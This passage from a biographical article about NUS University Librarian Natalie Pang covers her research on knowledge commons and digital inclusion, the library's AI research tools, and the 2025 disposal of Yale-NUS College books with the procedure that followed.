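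Pang's argument for inclusion goes beyond devices and skills. In an April 2022 commentary, she called for more attention to bias in smart technology, "data citizenship" and platform cooperativism, in which users or workers own and run online platforms. According to CTIC, she presented cooperatives as a way for communities to limit online harms and the commercial power of platforms. Under the access framework, big technology companies would have to help pay for inclusion, but cooperatives would also change who controls the services.

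She made a related argument in "Sustainable Considerations for Inclusive Digital Futures", a chapter on Southeast Asia for the Pacific Forum. In *A Conversation with Dr. Natalie Pang*, the forum's interview about the chapter, she said digital literacy needed to improve quickly because of growing concerns about privacy and algorithms. She also warned that electronic waste, mainly from large data centres, can harm the environment and the health of people nearby.

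Her concern about waste is in tension with the goal of a device for every person. The 2021 report suggested putting laptops on school book lists every three or four years, about as long as a new one lasts, which would mean regularly discarding old ones. Refurbishing them reduces waste, but older laptops may run outdated software without current security protection. As a partial answer, the same report suggested repair services and lessons in device maintenance at places people already visit, including public libraries.

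## Knowledge as a shared resource, from doctoral thesis to university library

Before she studied access to laptops and data plans, Pang studied how communities look after knowledge that belongs to all their members. Such knowledge is called a knowledge commons, such as a public library's collection or the articles on Wikipedia. The term comes from the commons, which was originally land that villagers shared, for example to graze animals.

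In *Cultivating the women on farms gathering community*, a paper she wrote at Monash University, Pang follows the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's account of a commons, in which people share a resource without the usual constraints of a market, but within certain limits.

To explain how such limits arise, she used Giddens's structuration theory, the source of the "duality" in her later essay on activism. In this theory, social structures shape what people do, and people make and remake those structures by acting. People draw on shared meanings to communicate, on resources to exercise power, and on norms to approve or punish behaviour. Each time they do so, they reinforce or alter those meanings, resources and norms.

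Pang also drew on Wanda Orlikowski, who applied structuration theory to technology. People design a computer system, which then helps and limits them, and the way they use it gradually changes the institution around it. Pang acknowledged the common criticism that the theory is too general to apply easily. Researchers can use it to find good questions to ask about a museum or library, but they can rarely use it to predict what will happen there.

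### The doctoral thesis

Pang wrote her thesis under Don Schauder in Monash's Faculty of Information Technology. In the online version, *The knowledge commons in Victoria and Singapore* (2017), she asks how far museums and libraries work as systems through which communities create and share lasting knowledge. She also asks whether participatory design, in which users help design what they will use, could turn these institutions into partnerships, and whether the answers depend on national culture.

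Pang studied four cases: Museum Victoria's work with a group of farm women, the Asian Civilisations Museum in Singapore, and the public libraries of Victoria and of Singapore. She relied mostly on interviews and observation, but at Museum Victoria she also did some action research, an approach she used again with charities in 2020. She analysed differences between countries using Geert Hofstede's model, which compares national cultures on dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of authority.

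Pang sorted her findings into types of resource, types of collective process and cultural dimensions, and combined them in one model. In keeping with structuration theory, communities help to create and sustain a cultural institution through what they do together, and the institution affects what they can do next. Communities can gain more influence over the institution through participatory design and information technology.

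She then turned the model into a tool to help institutions and communities plan for closer involvement. She illustrated it with examples of collective action from her own research, so it still needed testing on new cases. The comparison between countries is also difficult because, although the two library systems are a reasonable match, a museum project with farm women and the Asian Civilisations Museum differ in far more than national culture.

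### The Women on Farms Gathering

The museum case began with women from farms in Victoria, who first met at Warragul in 1990 and then every year in a different place. They brought stories and symbolic objects, including an irrigation shovel, a jar of soil and seeds, a computer motherboard and a cow pat. Nobody thought of these things as heritage until 2001, when organisers brought together items from past gatherings for a display at Beechworth.

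Committee members then approached Museum Victoria because they wanted a neutral, central institution to secure the collection's future. Twenty-one women formed a heritage group, which signed an agreement with the museum in 2003. More than 260 people witnessed it by signing a three-metre scroll.

Pang describes an attempt to keep the partnership equal. Museum staff joined the community's activities instead of inviting the women into the museum's programme, and held regular meetings about how the women could take ownership of the collection. The partners then built a digital version of the collection, organised around stories as well as objects.

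Before the group went online, people had to attend a gathering to contribute. The website let people outside the group contribute too. One member said she was excited to connect with women she had never met who had similar stories. Pang noticed that this comment also distinguished the community from "the public". The website gave members a stronger sense of belonging and made them more aware of who was outside the community.

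The museum kept considerable power. Its curators selected objects and added interpretations before putting them online, while chosen members of the community decided which stories the public could see. Contributors signed a form that allowed the museum to use their recollections in exhibitions, research and teaching, and on its website. Pang wrote that the rules on copyright and access would need more negotiation. She acknowledged that her single qualitative case study was exploratory, and she had not yet evaluated the website's effects on the women or the museum.

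### Two replies to the "tragedy of the commons"

Pang used this case to answer the ecologist Garrett Hardin, whose 1968 essay argued that a freely shared resource ends in ruin. A herder who adds an animal to a common pasture gets all the profit from it, while all the herders share the damage from the extra grazing. So every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

Pang replied that digital knowledge is not used up. A thousand people can read a farm woman's story online and leave it intact for the next reader. Knowledge can even gain value from use, and she cited research that found Wikipedia's articles improve as people edit them more.

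She also replied to Hardin, following Peter Levine, that a commons can be managed. Hardin assumed that no one controls the pasture, but the state, a non-profit organisation or the community can own a resource and set rules for it. In Victoria the community had voluntary ownership, while the museum took responsibility for keeping the collection going.

The reply about management is the stronger one because it also covers printed books and physical objects. Reading a digital file does not wear it out, but somebody still has to pay for servers and curators. Neglect is usually a bigger threat to a shared archive than the overuse Hardin described. The farm women went to the museum because their collection might not have lasted without help, and nobody was likely to overuse it.

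### Priorities as University Librarian

As University Librarian, Pang now helps run a commons much larger than the one she studied. In her foreword to the NUS Libraries review of 2025, she wrote that the internet's promise to democratise access to information had "rapidly unravelled", and that the largest academic library in Singapore should fight for open access, which makes research free for anyone to read.

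Many journals pay for open access by charging authors. NUS Libraries negotiates agreements with publishers that waive or reduce these charges for NUS authors. It reports that the agreements supported 555 open-access papers in 2025 and saved an estimated US$1.55 million, or about US$2,800 per paper. It also encourages authors to put a free version of their work in the university's repository, ScholarBank@NUS. NUS Libraries joins Singapore's other autonomous universities in bargaining with publishers for subscriptions and open-access deals.

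These agreements give more people access to NUS research, but they don't help authors at universities that can't afford one. Pang herself wrote in *‘Weeding’ unneeded books from libraries is not a crime against culture* (2025), an article for *Times Higher Education*, that well-funded libraries can buy such deals while independent scholars and people in poorer institutions or countries are "locked out". She was due to speak in August 2026 on what is broken in open access, according to NUS Libraries' *Speakers & Topics*. The library planned to launch a framework for "open and equitable" publishing at the same session.

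Her other priorities also involve sharing what a rich university has:

- **Training:** A five-day leadership course for university librarians, TULLIP, had 30 participants in its first year, according to NUS Libraries' *Dreaming Big, Doing Good*, the review of 2024. Funded fellowships later helped early-career librarians from underserved regions to attend.
- **Heritage:** Pang conceived Heritage Champions, which trains and funds students to run community heritage projects. Twelve groups pitched ideas in November 2024, and judges chose five. By September 2026 the programme could show ten projects, including a children's book about roadside ice-cream sellers and recreated wartime meals, as reported by GengHui (2026), in *Forgotten heritage comes to life by students via Temasek Foundation-NUS Libraries programme*.
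- **Combined search:** NUS Libraries launched NUSearch+ in 2025, which lets people search the library and the NUS Museum together for the first time.

The project closest to her thesis is a digital repository of manuscripts from the Bugis and Makassar peoples of Sulawesi, in Indonesia. NUS Libraries built it with the university's Department of Southeast Asian Studies and Universitas Muslim Indonesia. It began with the papers of Daeng Paduppa, a Bugis prince, and the team found five more manuscripts on a field trip. They also recorded a shipbuilder, a captain and a ritual specialist, so the repository combines documents with spoken memories, as the farm women's collection did. NUS Libraries does not explain whether people in Sulawesi help decide what goes online, which would have been a central question in Pang's thesis.

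### Artificial intelligence in the library

Pang's own statements on AI are brief. In her foreword for 2025, she wrote that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "continue to upend" how people find and process information, and that the library had to adapt. She did not say whether the change was mostly good or bad.

She was more positive in July 2026, when the university unveiled AI Sense Maker, a research tool from NUS Libraries and the university's IT department. Pang said researchers have enough information but lack time and clarity, and that the tool gives them a starting point by connecting ideas across trusted sources. "Rather than replacing critical thinking, it helps people ask better questions," she said in FutureCIO's *NUS Libraries unveils new conversational AI platform* (2026).

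The tool uses a model from OpenAI. It searches by meaning, so it can find relevant sources that use different words from the question. It then offers summaries, references and a map of related concepts. NUS Libraries planned to launch it on 20 August with 150,000 digitised items from ScholarBank and its special collections, including books from the 17th century.

Limiting the tool to known collections makes it easier for students to check an answer against its source, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Pang made her claim about critical thinking before the official launch, and students can be tempted to skip the reading when they have a good summary. The library could test the claim by comparing students who use the tool with students who use ordinary search, looking at which sources they read and what they misunderstand.

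NUS Libraries had already added an AI research assistant to NUSearch+ in 2025. The assistant finds and summarises material in the library's collection. Librarians also taught AI literacy, meaning how to use these tools well and judge their output, in courses for students of healthcare, dentistry, public health and science, and in orientation sessions and workshops. Students from Pang's department ran a social media campaign on responsible use. The library reports these activities but not whether students became better at spotting errors.

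Her colleagues do much of this work. Magdeline Ng, the Vice University Librarian, leads digital strategy and was due to speak in August on whether copyright and licences allow people to put library material into AI tools. Ng's *Learning to Learn with AI* (2026) presented the library's approach to teaching students with different levels of AI literacy. The university sets the broader policy. It arranged ChatGPT Edu for all students and staff from 31 August and made an AI module compulsory for new students, according to CNA's *NUS students to get ChatGPT access; AI module compulsory for incoming freshmen* (2026).

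### The Yale-NUS books

Pang's leadership of NUS Libraries faced a public test in May 2025, when Yale-NUS College, a liberal arts college that NUS had founded with Yale University, was closing. The library system had to absorb the college's collection of about 45,000 books. It moved 36,000 to its other libraries and marked the remaining 9,000 for removal.

On 20 May students saw bags of books going onto a recycling truck. They said staff first told them the books were for donation, then admitted that a company would shred them, according to Times Higher Education's *NUS U-turns after decision to bin 9,000 books sparks outrage* (2025). Pang said the university contacted the company at about 2 p.m., asked for the books back, and offered to pay and to send people to sort them. The company said the call came at about 3 p.m. and that by then it was too late, Malay Mail (2025) reported. It recycled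 about 500 books, and NUS Libraries stopped the removal of the other 8,500.

Pang apologised for an "operational lapse" in her first statement, which NUS Libraries posted on Telegram. She said staff had offered the excess books to faculty members but not to students. The next day, two Yale-NUS professors told CNA that nobody had informed them that they could claim the books, according to a summary by Library Learning Space (2025).

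Both accounts could be true if staff contacted only some of the faculty. But the statement suggested that professors had been given a fair chance, and Pang soon retreated from it. On 21 May she also apologised for not contacting faculty widely enough, according to The Star's *500 Yale-NUS books in Singapore disposed of* (2025). The library wrote in its review of the year that staff had not adequately followed the usual steps for either faculty or students. None of these accounts specifies which professors received an offer.

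Pang said the library had not known students wanted the books, because earlier giveaways had attracted little demand. Critics found this hard to accept because the university had spent about two years preparing to rehome the collection. Four days before the truck came, ten student volunteers had sent more than 500 other books to a second-hand seller in about four hours, according to RICE Media's *The Symbolic Weight of Yale-NUS’s Discarded Books*.

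The giveaway that followed also counts against her explanation. It opened on 28 May to people connected with the college, and only about 2,000 books were left by the end of the first day. Mothership (2025) reported that NUS Libraries closed it before the public could attend. The publicity probably increased demand, but the library could have learned of at least some interest by asking.

### Was it wrong to remove them?

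Weeding is the routine review and removal of titles from a library's collection. Andrew Hui, who had taught at Yale-NUS from the start and requested hundreds of books for its library, accepts that all libraries do it. In *Yale-NUS’ book dumping was a tiny crime against culture* (Hui, 2025), published that June, he objects to removing books because of low demand. He argues that past borrowing cannot show what a future reader will need. He thinks a university library should keep obscure and unfashionable books because few other places will, and someone may one day read a forgotten book in a new way.

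The library's own figures help his case. NUS Libraries had about three million print books and journals in 2025 and recorded 39,572 print loans, or about one loan for every 77 items. People also read books without borrowing them, but by these figures most of the collection has "low use", so low use can't be enough to decide what to remove.

In her reply, Pang argued that weeding serves the purpose Hui cares about, because a university's subjects change and a library that never removes anything has less room for new fields. She denied that accountants had decided what to keep. She pointed out that a library run on the cost of shelf space would not have spent 120 years building a collection of more than four million titles, with private papers and centuries-old manuscripts.

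Pang also argued that unequal access does more damage to cultural memory than weeding. Readers lose knowledge when they cannot afford a database, when a digital format becomes obsolete, or when libraries favour publications in English over oral traditions and local archives. Even a book giveaway on campus mostly helps people who already have good access. She wanted libraries to send more of their weeded books to poorer libraries.

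Much of the disagreement depends on what the 9,000 books were. In her article, Pang called them duplicates that the library expected few people to use. If so, readers could still find every title elsewhere at NUS, and Hui's concern about forgotten works would mostly not apply. But in May, The Star had reported that the books were duplicates or had low use. Any that were not duplicates would be the books Hui wanted to protect. Without a list of titles, outsiders can't tell how many of the books were not duplicates.

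Pang did not respond to one of Hui's more troubling claims, that weeks before the truck came, student assistants had been told to scratch hundreds of the college's DVDs with penknives so that nobody could play them. The need to remove duplicates would not explain destroying discs that others might have wanted.

Pang's case for weeding is sound, but it does not address the students' complaint about how NUS made the decision. In their petition, they criticised "opaque decision-making", and one graduate told RICE Media that students would have helped if the library had been short of time or staff. Pang had argued in her thesis for involving communities in the institutions that hold their knowledge, but at Yale-NUS her library left out people who had used the collection and wanted to help save it.

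### The new procedure

Under the procedure Pang announced in May 2025, staff contact faculty and other academic libraries more widely, then offer the remaining books to students, alumni and the public at adoption fairs. They offer what is left to second-hand bookshops and recycle books only as a last resort. NUS Libraries later added oversight to check that staff have made these offers before any books leave.

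The change is substantial because the library had given away few books before. Pang said the total was "at least 5,000" over 15 years, just over half the number it marked for removal at Yale-NUS alone.

A second fair was due on 14 June 2025, and NUS Libraries promised to hold one every year from August 2026. It scheduled the next for 22 and 23 August outside the Central Library, according to its *Book Adoption and Exchange Fair* (2026). Members of the public would be able to take library books home for free and swap up to three of their own. The notice was published before the fair, so it does not confirm that the fair took place or how many books were taken or swapped.
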